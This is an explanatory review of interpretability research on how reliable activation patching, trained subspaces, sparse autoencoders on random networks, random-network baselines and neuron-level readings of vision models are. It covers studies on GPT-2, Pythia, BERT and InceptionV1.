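Researchers can't test every direction in a large model, so they often train one. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find a direction that, when patched, changes the output in a chosen way. Makelov and colleagues ran it on GPT-2 small and the indirect object identification (IOI) task, where the model must choose the name that appears only once. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this signal to copy the right name. It had also found that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little.

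The researchers trained one direction in the hidden neurons of that MLP and another in the residual stream just after it. A successful patch would make the model answer as if the two names had swapped places. They tested both directions on sentences with new names, objects, places and templates.

The MLP compresses the activity of its 3,072 hidden neurons to 768 numbers, which erases at least 2,304 dimensions of that activity. These dimensions are disconnected, so the researchers could split the trained direction into a disconnected part and a remainder. Every direction in the residual stream can affect some later layer, so there they counted a part as disconnected if it could not directly affect where three of the name-copying heads attend.

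| What the researchers patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP, layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its remainder, without the disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its remainder, without the disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

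A fall of more than 100% means that the model on average scores the wrong name above the right one. Patching the whole MLP slightly increased GPT-2's margin for the right name, but patching a single direction inside the same MLP cut the margin by almost half. Most of that reduction disappeared when the disconnected part of the direction was removed, as in the toy network.

The evidence for the direction in the residual stream was much stronger. Its cosine similarity with the direction to which the name-copying heads' attention is most sensitive was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. The heads in layers 7 and 8 also write to it. Its position matters too, because everything that earlier layers pass on at the last token goes through the residual stream, while information can easily bypass an MLP.

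The researchers expect the problem to be common for the same reason. An MLP that plays no part in a task still receives the information in the residual stream, so its neurons will vary with that information. Its output weights can write in nearly any direction that later heads might read. DAS only has to combine these two properties, and it could still do so after the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers.

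### Changing a fact without finding where it is stored

The experiment on factual recall used GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The peer-reviewed version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* reports using 40 pairs of facts covering eight relations. A pair could be that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and the Colosseum is in Rome. For each pair, the researchers trained a direction in an MLP to make the model give the second fact's answer when asked about the first.

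Patching along the trained directions often changed the answer, but the effect disappeared when the researchers removed the disconnected part. Patching the whole MLP did almost nothing. The difference between the two prompts' activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the disconnected part and about 0.4 with the remainder.

These patches are closely related to a method for editing facts in a model. ROME (rank-one model editing) changes the output weights *W* of one MLP to

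*W*′ = *W* + *a b*ᵀ

where *a* and *b* are vectors. Let *k* be the neurons' activity on the Eiffel Tower prompt and *k*′ their activity on the Colosseum prompt. Patching along *v* adds (*v* · *k*′ − *v* · *k*) *Wv* to the MLP's output. If *a* is that vector and *b* is any vector with *b* · *k* = 1, the edit adds exactly the same thing. Every patch of this kind therefore has a matching edit, whether or not the MLP had anything to do with the fact. The edit also applies to all other tokens, but in practice the model's predictions hardly differed.

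Changing activity along one direction can only approximately reproduce a ROME edit, but Makelov and colleagues came close in layers 20 to 35. They scored each change by how far it moved the model towards the new answer, where 1 meant certainty. When they removed the disconnected part of the direction, every score was below 0.001.

This would explain an earlier finding by other researchers that ROME works even in layers where tests had not located the fact. An edited layer can write "Rome" into the residual stream without having stored "Paris". This does not matter if the goal is only to change the answer, but it means that a successful edit does not show that the fact was in that layer.

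### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). The two sides overlap, because Geiger was first author of the paper that introduced DAS and also co-authored the peer-reviewed version of Makelov et al.'s paper.

Wu and colleagues mainly argue that the test for an illusion also rejects good explanations. They applied it to unit three in the toy network, which both sides regard as the right answer. The output responds only to changes along its weights, (0, 2, 1). Unit three is the direction (0, 0, 1), which splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). When they patched along the remainder, the output was 1.8 instead of 5, so by this test unit three would be an illusion too.

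The number depends on the length of the remainder, which is about 0.45. Makelov and colleagues' code rescales the remainder to length 1. The hidden state then becomes (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, which removes the failure. Wu and colleagues wrongly say in a footnote that rescaling would make the failure even larger.

Rescaling doesn't fix the test, because the misleading mix of units one and two then passes as well. Both candidates fail without rescaling, so the test can't distinguish them either way. A network with a single output responds to only one direction, so every remainder points the same way. The test is more informative for an MLP that outputs 768 numbers, because the remainders can point in different directions.

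Makelov and colleagues concede that the toy network's hidden layer can be described in rotated coordinates, where the misleading direction takes the place of unit three. We therefore cannot tell from the network's arithmetic whether the direction or the unit is real. In GPT-2, they rely on evidence that attention heads and MLPs do different jobs and are sensible units to study separately. Someone who analysed the layer-8 MLP and the nearby heads as one unit would have much less reason to call the patched direction illusory.

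Wu and colleagues also criticise the experiments. They regard a direction that switches 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything, since they routinely see far higher rates and reached about 85% in a study of another model. They argue that the fall in logit difference can mislead, because moving the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 already counts as a fall of about 50%. This matters less for GPT-2, whose average logit difference on the task is about 3.5, so a fall of 46.7% is about 1.6 logits. Three components with that effect would be enough to change the answer. Still, this direction would probably not have misled a researcher who looked only at changed answers.

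Their objection to the work on facts is stronger. Each direction was trained and tested on the same pair, so DAS may only have found a way to output one particular answer. The peer-reviewed paper itself suggests that the effect is strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset. The result shows that someone can build a misleading patch for a given fact, but not how often a properly tested direction would be misleading. The IOI experiment doesn't have this weakness.

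The two sides agree on the IOI measurements. Wu and colleagues repeated them and got 4% for the MLP and 70% for the residual stream. They also expect directions like the one in the MLP to be common, and they see these directions as facts about the geometry of representations, which interpretability methods ought to discover.

The MLP may contain two signals about the names that normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely, partly because every MLP between two communicating heads would need such a pair. Even if the MLP did contain both signals, the patch would not show that it normally helps to choose the name. Wu and colleagues have a good case against the label and against using the row of numbers from one test as a definition, but they don't show that we can infer the model's ordinary mechanism from a successful patch.

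### Why a trained direction can beat the whole state

Patching the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues endorsed lowered the logit difference by 140.7%, more than the 123.6% from patching the entire residual stream. Tanyel and Ayvaz explain in *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) how a part can have a larger effect than the whole.

Let Δ be the difference between two activations and *w* the sensitivity of the output to each of their entries. For small changes, patching along *v* has the effect

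effect(*v*) = (*w* · *v*)(*v* · Δ)

and the effects of a full set of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of the whole patch. In the toy network, where this is exact, Δ = (4, 0, 4) and *w* = (0, 2, 1). The equal mix of units one and two has an effect of +4. The opposite mix, (1, −1, 0)/√2, has an effect of −4, and unit three has +4. The total is 4, as expected for a change from 1 to 5. A part can exceed the whole only if the rest pushes the output back.

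DAS usually trains a direction by rewarding it for making the new answer more likely, so it tends to find parts whose opposition it can leave out. Just before the output, if all prompts share one direction that determines the answer, the largest possible effect relative to the whole patch is

½ (1 + 1/cos θ)

where θ is the angle between that direction and the average change in the activations. At 60° the best direction has 1.5 times the effect of the whole patch, and at 80° about 3.4 times.

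Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. When they changed only the training objective, rewarding DAS for matching the effect of the whole patch, most of the excess disappeared. They also mapped six small models layer by layer. At 4,630 locations, patching the whole state had no clear effect, but at 4,300 of these, patching a direction trained in the usual way had a clear effect. Most of these effects were small, and the median was 4% of the effect of switching the whole prompt.

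An excess alone doesn't prove that a direction is wrong, since the endorsed direction in GPT-2 has one. The misleading direction in the toy network has no excess, because its effect is exactly the same as that of the whole patch. Tanyel and Ayvaz say their comparison measures the size of an effect, not whether the direction represents the variable.

### A head's score includes the rest of the model

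Patching a whole component avoids the search for a direction, but its score is not a pure measure of that component either. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, separate the score into the component's own effect and an interaction with everything else:

effect of corrupting it in the clean run = effect of restoring it in the corrupted run + interaction

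The interaction is zero if the component makes the same difference whatever the other components are doing. In GPT-2 small, it can be almost as large as the effect of restoring the component's clean output. Head 9 in layer 9 copies the correct name. Restoring its clean output in the corrupted run raised the logit difference by 2.575, more than for any other head. Corrupting its output in the clean run lowered the logit difference by only 0.294, so the interaction is 0.294 − 2.575 = −2.281.

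Researchers now usually corrupt components in the clean run, and in that test this head falls from 1st to 12th. Four heads that earlier researchers had labelled as backups fall from ranks 4–12 to ranks 15–128. The opposite test underrates different heads. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues restored heads one at a time, nine that help detect the repeated name ranked between 19th and 139th, compared with between 2nd and 26th in the usual test, because the corrupted prompts had no repeated name to detect.

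The choice of corrupted prompt strongly affects how closely the two tests agree. When the corrupted prompt only swapped the names, the two rankings of GPT-2 small's heads had a Spearman correlation of 0.919. With three different names, the correlation was 0.509, and in GPT-2 medium it was 0.15. A close match between the two tests may just mean that the prompts were very similar.

Interactions also make it hard to predict the effect of removing several heads. Ablating the 26 heads of the published circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit shift the output towards the right name when the circuit is intact and towards the wrong one when it is ablated.

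To test whether one head compensates for another, Vaidvanathan and colleagues removed the name-copying heads as a group and measured the backup heads again. The effect of head 2 in layer 10 grew from 0.05 to 0.31. But three of the four backups with negative interactions hardly changed, so a negative interaction is a reason to look for compensation but doesn't prove it. Fully accounting for interactions would require searching all combinations of heads, and even 26 heads have about 67 million subsets.

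Some pairs of heads do combine simply. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, asked whether a name-copying head keeps the same effect after an earlier head changes. If *Y*(*u*, *v*) is the logit difference with the earlier head set to *u* and the later one to *v*, and 0 stands for a head's clean output, they measure

*Y*(*u*, *v*) − *Y*(*u*, 0) − *Y*(0, *v*) + *Y*(0, 0)

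This is zero if the later head's effect carries over. In the median run it was only 2.62% of that head's typical effect, though it was considerably larger in individual cases. A repeat on 24 new prompts stayed within the size limits the researchers had set in advance, but their comparison with unrelated heads was inconclusive.

This result is compatible with the large interactions that Vaidvanathan and colleagues found. Kadu and colleagues fixed the later head's output, so they tested how the model combines the two heads' outputs, not whether the earlier head affects the later head's output. They also changed one earlier head at a time, whereas the score for head 9 in layer 9 reflects a change in the whole prompt.

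### Checks on a successful patch

An experienced researcher who gets a striking result from a trained direction will patch the whole component next. This takes little time and would have raised suspicion about the MLP in GPT-2, where the two patches had effects of opposite sign. Three public benchmarks for such methods, CausalGym, RAVEL and MIB, already report patching the whole component as a baseline. In CausalGym's published results, DAS typically scores two to three times the baseline, which readers could easily take to mean that it is a better method.

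The OwnEffect library, which Tanyel and Ayvaz released with their paper, automates this comparison for a direction found by any method. It reports both effects and their ratio, with uncertainty intervals. It also repeats the patch with attention frozen to measure how much of the effect depends on changes in where heads attend. Because a location may matter only in combination with another, the library also swaps it together with one other region of the same layer. It needs at most five patched runs per pair of prompts.

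In one example, a small Qwen model reads a film review, and the researchers patch its state at the word "cherished" in layer 10. Patching the trained direction has 8.5 times the effect of patching the whole state, and 89% of the direction's effect disappears when they freeze attention. These results are a good reason not to cite the direction as evidence that the model stores the review's sentiment at that point.

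| Check | What the software does | What the researcher still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Patch the whole component | OwnEffect runs the comparison and gives intervals | Which component to compare, and what an excess means |
| Test on new prompts | OwnEffect measures the effect on the pairs it receives | Which names, templates and facts would expose overfitting |
| Look for compensation | Patching libraries can remove any chosen group of heads | Which heads might do the same job |

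Testing on new prompts can reveal overfitting only if they differ from the training prompts in the relevant way. Makelov and colleagues found that DAS overfitted when its training sentences contained few names, and new sentences with the same names might not have revealed this. But their misleading MLP direction also worked on new names and templates, so passing this test doesn't show that the model normally uses the direction.

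The search for compensation depends most on prior knowledge. Patching the backup heads in GPT-2 one by one had little effect. Researchers found them by removing groups of heads, guided by a hypothesis about what those heads did.

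## Explanations found in untrained networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a readable explanation found in one can't be describing something the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with random weights and scored the features with the usual automated metrics. In many cases, the scores were similar to those for trained models.

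### SAEs on random weights

Heap and colleagues used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model, which differ in their weights and embeddings, the vectors a model first turns its tokens into.

| Version | Embeddings | All other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Before training | Original random values | Original random values |
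| Randomised | Noise with the same mean and variance as the trained values | The same kind of noise |
| Randomised, embeddings kept | Trained | The same kind of noise |
| Control | New noise every time a token occurs | Trained |

In the control, the word "the" gets a different random vector at each occurrence, so the activations carry no consistent trace of the text.

The researchers trained SAEs on 100 million tokens of ordinary training text, with dictionaries 64 times as long as the activation vector and 32 features active at once. They sampled 100 features from each SAE, and a Llama model with 70 billion parameters described each one from passages that activated it. The same model then saw passages with some tokens marked and used the description to judge whether the feature was active on those tokens. The score is an AUROC, so 0.5 is chance.

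For the largest Pythia model, the curves for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. Random versions of the smallest models scored relatively low, but the gap between trained and random versions narrowed with model size. Trained and random versions also had broadly similar reconstruction measures. On Pythia-1B, SAEs with dictionaries only twice as long as the activation vector and four active features reconstructed the activations much worse, but their descriptions still scored about the same.

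The features did differ in how many tokens they responded to. Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p*(*t*) log *p*(*t*)

where *p*(*t*) is the share of a feature's activity that falls on token *t*. With logarithms to base 2, a feature active only on "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally active on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. It was generally lower in the random models, whose features did not become more complex in later layers. Features that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions appeared only in the trained models.

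Some of the published examples show the difference clearly. A feature in layer 24 of a randomised model is active on the word "tasks", and one in layer 16 of an untrained model is active on "Fest". Other examples are less clear. Llama labelled a feature in layer 8 of the trained model as covering economic concepts, development and business, but the feature is active on the word "Development" in all three published passages.

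Anthropic researchers had run a similar check two years earlier. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), published on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues shuffled the weights of a one-layer transformer and trained an SAE on the result. The paper's appendix shows that the random model's features had a higher median automated score than the trained model's, although human scoring favoured the trained model. The researchers found that many of the random model's features were for single tokens, such as "span", "file" and "nature", which are easy to describe. They could make little sense of the rest. The median result doesn't fit the way Heap and colleagues cite this study, as one in which automated scores effectively separated random from trained models.

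### Why text leaves readable features in a random network

Any passage of text contains only a few of the words and topics that a language has, so the input is sparse before the model does anything to it. Suppose the vector *x* for a token is a sum of a few concept vectors,

*x* = *D z*

where the columns of *D* are the concept vectors and nearly all entries of *z* are zero. Multiplying by a random weight matrix *W* gives

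*W x* = (*W D*) *z*

The concept vectors now point in different directions, but the list *z* is unchanged. An SAE may therefore recover the same list from the random matrix's input as from its output.

A transformer also has nonlinear steps, so Heap and colleagues tested a small random MLP on artificial data with 512 sparse features in 256 dimensions. Before the MLP, SAEs could represent this data with far sparser activity than they needed for random noise, but after the MLP, the two were almost equally easy to represent. Random networks may therefore create sparse structure as well as preserve it, and the researchers leave open which effect matters more in a transformer.

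Sparse structure is not enough to make a feature readable. The control passed noise through trained layers, and its descriptions still scored near chance. A description works only if the activity is consistently linked to the words in the text, and even random embeddings provide that link as long as each word keeps the same vector. Language may be an unusually easy case. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess in which SAEs found considerably more meaningful structure in trained transformers than in random ones. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, doesn't have to be rare in the way most words are.

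### Random directions and random dictionaries

Researchers can also keep the trained model and randomise the part they are interpreting. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) did this with directions in BERT, an early Google language model, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They first read the sentences that most strongly activated single neurons in BERT's last layer. Neuron 221 appeared to respond to questions about the meaning of songs when the text came from the website Quora. Its top examples from Wikipedia began with dates, and those from novels described characters taking objects out of pockets or bags.

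Two annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or a random selection. Both found a pattern for 20 of 25 neurons (80%) and 27 of 33 random directions (82%), but for only 4 of 29 random selections of sentences. Across four datasets, each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns.

BERT places similar sentences close together, so the most extreme sentences in almost any direction tend to resemble each other. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the most extreme sentences in a given direction form a different group in each dataset. The patterns are real and come from a trained model, but they are weak evidence that a neuron has a special role. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommended checking every interpretation on several datasets.

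*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* extends the idea to the dictionary. It trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B while holding one part fixed at random values, either the encoder, which determines when each feature is active, or the decoder, which holds the feature directions. In a softer version, the decoder directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. In the paper's summary figures, the partly random SAEs scored close to ordinary ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 for automated descriptions, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting a concept with one feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts.

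Much of the agreement comes from the softer version, so these figures are weaker evidence against SAEs than they look. The softer version explained 79% of the variance in one comparison, against 85% for the ordinary SAE, but fixing the decoder or encoder completely lowered this to 58% or 60%. With a completely fixed decoder, the editing score was 0.57–0.62, against 0.72–0.74. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a learned component of length 0.6 at right angles to it. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so a component of 0.6 leaves a lot of room for learning.

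The result for detecting concepts is harder to dismiss. At one sparsity setting, an SAE with completely fixed random directions scored 0.70, the same as the ordinary SAE. Its encoder was trained, and among its 73,728 features, some will match a given concept by chance. The researchers present these results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on SAEs.

### The dead salmon argument

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. They found places in the salmon's brain where activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because they had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. If a researcher checks 600 meaningless correlations and accepts any result with a 5% or lower probability of arising by chance, about 30 will pass.

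*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects comparable results from research on neural networks:

| Method | Result with random networks |
|---|---|
| Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influence a classification | The maps can still look plausible after the weights are random |
| Probes | Probes recover information with surprisingly high accuracy |
| SAEs | Features look interpretable |
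| Circuit discovery | Exhaustive searches of toy networks find many incompatible explanations |
| Causal abstraction, which matches parts of a network to the steps of a proposed algorithm | A proof shows that existing methods can, in general, produce matches |

The paper treats explanations as statistical estimates because a researcher computes them from a limited number of prompts under particular assumptions, and another sample might have given a different answer. To make the estimate well defined, the researcher chooses the questions *q* that the explanation should answer, the kinds of explanation allowed, and a measure of error *D*. The best explanation *e* minimises the average error:

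*L*(*e*) = average over *q* of *D*(the network's answer to *q*, the answer predicted by *e*)

For a circuit, researchers might ask what the model outputs when everything outside the circuit is ablated. According to the paper, researchers should report the remaining error and how much the explanation varies with the prompts, random seeds and settings, and compare it with results from random networks. They can also compare a circuit with a randomly chosen one.

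With *B* random networks, of which *n* score at least as well as the real one, the paper calculates the *p*-value as

*p* = (1 + *n*) / (*B* + 1)

If three of 100 random networks match the real one, *p* is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 random networks, the lowest possible *p* is 1/21, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

The researchers ran this test on probes, with 100 random networks for each task:

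| What the probe predicted | Model | Layers clearly better than the random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | BERT | None |
| Parts of speech | BERT | Middle layers only |
| Latitude and longitude of named places | Pythia-160M | Final layers |

Every layer of BERT did far better than random guessing at classifying the sentiment of film reviews, which is the comparison many readers would expect, but did not clearly beat random networks. A random network still gives each word its own vector, so the average over a review records roughly which words it contains, and a probe can learn that "terrible" suggests a negative review. The result therefore doesn't show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. The later layers had a larger lead over the random networks, although the difference was not statistically significant.

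In the test on places, the random networks kept Pythia's trained embeddings, which alone explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The comparison therefore treats geographic information in the embeddings as part of the baseline, even though it came from training. A researcher who also randomised the embeddings would be asking a different question, so, according to the paper, authors should state which alternative they used.

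Random networks don't help researchers choose between explanations that fit the same trained network equally well. The paper gives an example in which an input *X*, either 0 or 1, is copied to two parts, *A* and *B*, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. A circuit with only *A*, one with only *B* and one with both all reproduce the output perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't decide between *A* and *B*, because they are interchangeable. The researcher has to run another test, such as setting *A* to 1 while *X* is 0. The network then outputs 1, but the circuit with only *B* outputs 0. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the explanations.

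### Judging structure by eye

Olah and Jermyn address the same danger by describing when a pattern is convincing evidence. A "signal of structure" counts only if the pattern cannot "have come from another source" besides the thing under study. Their example is Robert Hooke's drawing of cells under a microscope. A flaw in a lens can produce a flare, but not a detailed grid of compartments. The drawing would be convincing even if Hooke had looked at hundreds of dull samples and reported only this one, whereas a statistical test would have to correct for that selection.

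They distrust summary statistics because a single number hides most of the data. A standard example is Anscombe's quartet, four datasets with the same means, standard deviations and correlation that look very different when plotted. Researchers can use a number to choose between a few known hypotheses, but in a young field they may not have thought of the right one. A physicist in the 1800s who listed the possible sources of the Sun's energy would have missed nuclear physics.

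Their own example is the change to SAE training that at first looked promising, which Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes in detail. The usual penalty for sparsity grows in proportion to a feature's activity *x*, so training makes every active feature weaker than it should be. The team tried the penalty

(*A*/*B*) tanh(*B x*)

which pushes weak activity towards zero just as the usual penalty does, but levels off for strong activity, so there is little reason to shrink it. By the usual measures this was a clear success. At the same sparsity, the new SAEs preserved more of the model's performance, often by a wide margin.

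The researchers found the new SAEs' features much harder to interpret. Many more of them were active very often, some more than 10% of the time. The team varied both parameters over a wide range but could not fix the problem. A strong enough penalty should have eliminated these features, and the team had no good explanation for why it didn't. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports an even starker case from tests on artificial data, in which one SAE design explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only three of 3,200 true features.

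Both essays require researchers to rule out other sources of a pattern, and both cite saliency maps as a warning. Olah and Jermyn note that some of these maps look highly structured mainly because the original image is. They say the structure then gives no assurance about the network, and the researcher needs a separate argument or experiment. By their standard, a readable feature in a language model is not enough either, because the pattern has another obvious source in the text.

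To rule out the other source, Olah and Jermyn rely first on a person's judgment that nothing else could have produced so much detail, whereas *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls for building the alternative and running the same analysis on it. Judgment can fail when nobody thinks of the other source, as with neuron 221, where readers of any one dataset saw a convincing pattern. Comparing against a baseline can also mislead if the score measures the wrong thing. With the shuffled one-layer transformer, the score made the random model look better until the researchers read its features.

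The dead salmon paper exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to produce hypotheses. Much of what Olah and Jermyn defend is exploration, so the dispute is mainly over results that a researcher found by exploring and then presents as established. For these, the random baseline seems the better default, since it is often easy to run and doesn't rely on researchers to doubt patterns they found themselves. Someone still has to look at what the random network produced.

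### Where a feature for "the" comes from

Suppose a researcher trains an SAE on a language model and finds a feature that is active on every "the". To find out whether training put it there, the researcher trains the same kind of SAE on other versions of the model:

| Version of the model | What it means if the feature is still there |
|---|---|
| All weights random | The text and the architecture are enough to produce it |
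| Random layers, trained embeddings | The later layers did not have to learn it |
| Saved copy from early in training | If it was absent before training, it appeared by this point |

The feature will probably still appear in the first comparison, because "the" has the same vector at every occurrence even when that vector is random. The trained model may still use the feature, and ablating it in that model would test this. But the researcher can't cite the feature's existence as evidence of anything the model learned.

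A more selective feature leaves more for training to explain. In one of their dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found over a hundred features that respond mainly to "the" in different contexts. One feature in their smallest dictionary is most active on "the" in mathematical text. A random network could produce a weak version of this feature, since random attention heads also mix in earlier words, and some features of the shuffled model were active on scattered parts of mathematical markup or code.

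A fair test therefore compares the best candidates from each network. The researcher scores every feature in the trained model's dictionary on how well it separates "the" in mathematics from "the" elsewhere, then does the same for 20 random networks. The scoring should use passages that weren't used to find the feature, from more than one collection of text. If the best feature from the trained model scores higher than the best from all 20 random networks, *p* is about 0.048.

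The feature's effect on the output is a more direct test. This feature makes words such as "denominator", "remainder" and "theorem" more likely to come next. Bricken and colleagues point out that their SAE was trained only on activity inside the MLP, without access to the weights that turn this activity into predictions. If the feature has a sensible effect through those weights, that must be due to the model. They asked Claude to judge, from a feature's description, which output tokens the feature would promote. Claude's median accuracy was 74% for the trained model and 50%, or chance, for the shuffled one. A one-layer model suits this test because its features act almost directly on the output. In a deeper model, the researcher would have to change the feature's activity and run the remaining layers.

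The label "'the' in mathematics" could be wrong even if the feature passes every comparison, because random baselines test only whether training produced a pattern, not what the pattern means. This feature also activates on words like "special" and "this" when a mathematical noun phrase follows. Bricken and colleagues noticed that it could be described by what it predicts, a noun phrase in mathematical text, which accounts for those words as well as "the".

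## The car detector in a vision model, read one way in 2020 and another in 2026

Researchers can also misread a pattern that does come from training. In 2019, Chris Olah and Nick Cammarata, then both at OpenAI, found a circuit in a vision model that they took as evidence of superposition. The circuit became a standard argument against interpreting networks neuron by neuron. In October 2026, Cammarata, now at Goodfire, published a new reading of the same circuit, in which the network has no hidden features.

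### A car spread over dog neurons

The model is InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers introduced in 2014. It sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, more than 100 of which are dog breeds. *Zoom In* (2020), an article by Olah, Cammarata and four colleagues, describes a neuron in a middle layer that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. Olah and his colleagues then followed the neuron's output into the next layer, where the car signal seemed to spread over a set of neurons that detect dogs.

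The network already had a clean car neuron, so the researchers thought that mixing cars with dogs must have some advantage, and they proposed that it saved neurons. Cammarata now says they thought the network had put the car in "a high-dimensional hiding place", from which later neurons could read it back.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose a car adds 0.5 to the activity of each of four dog neurons, while a dog adds 1 to only one of them. A later neuron that gives each of the four a weight of 0.5 receives

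car: 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1

dog: 1 × 0.5 = 0.5

With a threshold of 0.75, the later neuron responds only to the car. The four neurons now store five concepts, and this causes few errors as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

If this is how networks save space, the choice of neurons is arbitrary. Training could have stored the car among bird neurons almost as well, so what activates a neuron reveals little about its purpose. Neuron 4e:55, which responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, seemed to confirm this. Researchers concluded that they had to untangle a network before they could study it. In practice, this meant training a second model such as an SAE, the method Google DeepMind later cut back on. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists other reasons for this conclusion: poor automatic explanations of neurons, representations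 that appeared to change between layers, and facts that seemed to be spread over many neurons.

### Front-facing objects and V shapes

The label "dog neuron" came largely from feature visualisation, in which an algorithm adjusts the pixels of an image to make a neuron as active as possible. Leiphone's Chinese news report on the essay, *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, explains that Cammarata no longer trusts those images because the training set has far more dogs than cars, so the algorithm tends to produce a picture of a dog even if the neuron responds to something more general. Cammarata's team made the algorithm stay close to the activity that real photographs produce, and also looked at what suppresses each neuron.

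The team concluded that the supposed dog neurons detect symmetrical objects facing the camera, which include cars seen from the front. Neuron 4e:55 appears to detect V shapes. A fox's pointed face, a flame and the spray from a fireboat all activate it, and round faces, balls and wheels suppress it.

Cammarata's main objection to the old reading is that "nothing reads that combination". Leiphone reports that the team traced gradients through the circuit and ablated parts of it. In the team's account, the car signal combines with the information that the object faces forward, then continues to later circuits for both cars and dogs. Later neurons therefore use the output of the supposed dog neurons, but the team did not find one that recovers a hidden car from their combined activity, as the neuron in the example does. Cammarata also reports never having seen another such circuit and knows of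 no other published example.

These experiments address the main gap in the 2020 argument, but they can't easily rule out every way later neurons might use a car signal. Several neurons could recover the car together, so ablating one at a time might have little effect. Photographs of cars from the side would help separate the two interpretations. If the neurons detect front-facing objects, a side view should activate them much less, whereas a hidden car signal should be present whenever the car neuron is active.

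Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, even if Cammarata is wrong about what these neurons detect. An earlier research note, *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, points out that a network with enough neurons for all its features may still have polysemantic neurons if the features' directions don't line up with the neurons.

### Why the last layers looked incoherent

When researchers first studied InceptionV1, they found almost none of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. Cammarata blames flaws in the architecture that made the later layers overflow, and weak tools that made the problem look worse. With ordinary improvements to the architecture and the same model size and training data, Cammarata finds 99–100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. Smaller versions have one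 neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones have separate neurons for specific kinds.

The 99–100% figure describes the improved network, not the 2014 one. Both the network and the tools changed, so the figure doesn't show how much each contributed. Leiphone says the original network also became much more legible with the new tools, but Cammarata acknowledges that the 2014 architecture still produces messy deep layers when retrained.

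The team also tried to force superposition. According to Leiphone, it reduced one early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. This layer has no residual stream, so information couldn't bypass it. All ten neurons were interpretable but covered broader categories. For example, one neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles.

This is evidence against the idea that any network with too few neurons starts combining unrelated concepts in the same neurons. It is a weaker test of superposition in general, because the theory predicts the most sharing of neurons among concepts that rarely occur together. Curves appear in almost every photograph, so storing several kinds in the same neurons would cause constant interference. A layer that distinguishes hundreds of rare objects would be a stronger test.

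*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, however, compared neurons in AlexNet, another old vision model, with principal components, the directions in which activity varies most. Explanations based on neurons were less complete and less interpretable. Cammarata could attribute this to AlexNet's age, but then whether neurons are legible would depend on the architecture, and researchers would have to check each new kind of model.

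### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining odd combinations to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gradually comes to respond to related things during training. In a language model, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think it combined two unrelated patterns.

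This explanation needs a strict test. Leiphone illustrates it with a chain of concepts for one neuron that runs from yellow rapeseed flowers to broccoli by way of yellow objects, round objects and dogs in fields of flowers. With enough steps, a critic could probably invent an equally plausible chain between two concepts chosen at random.

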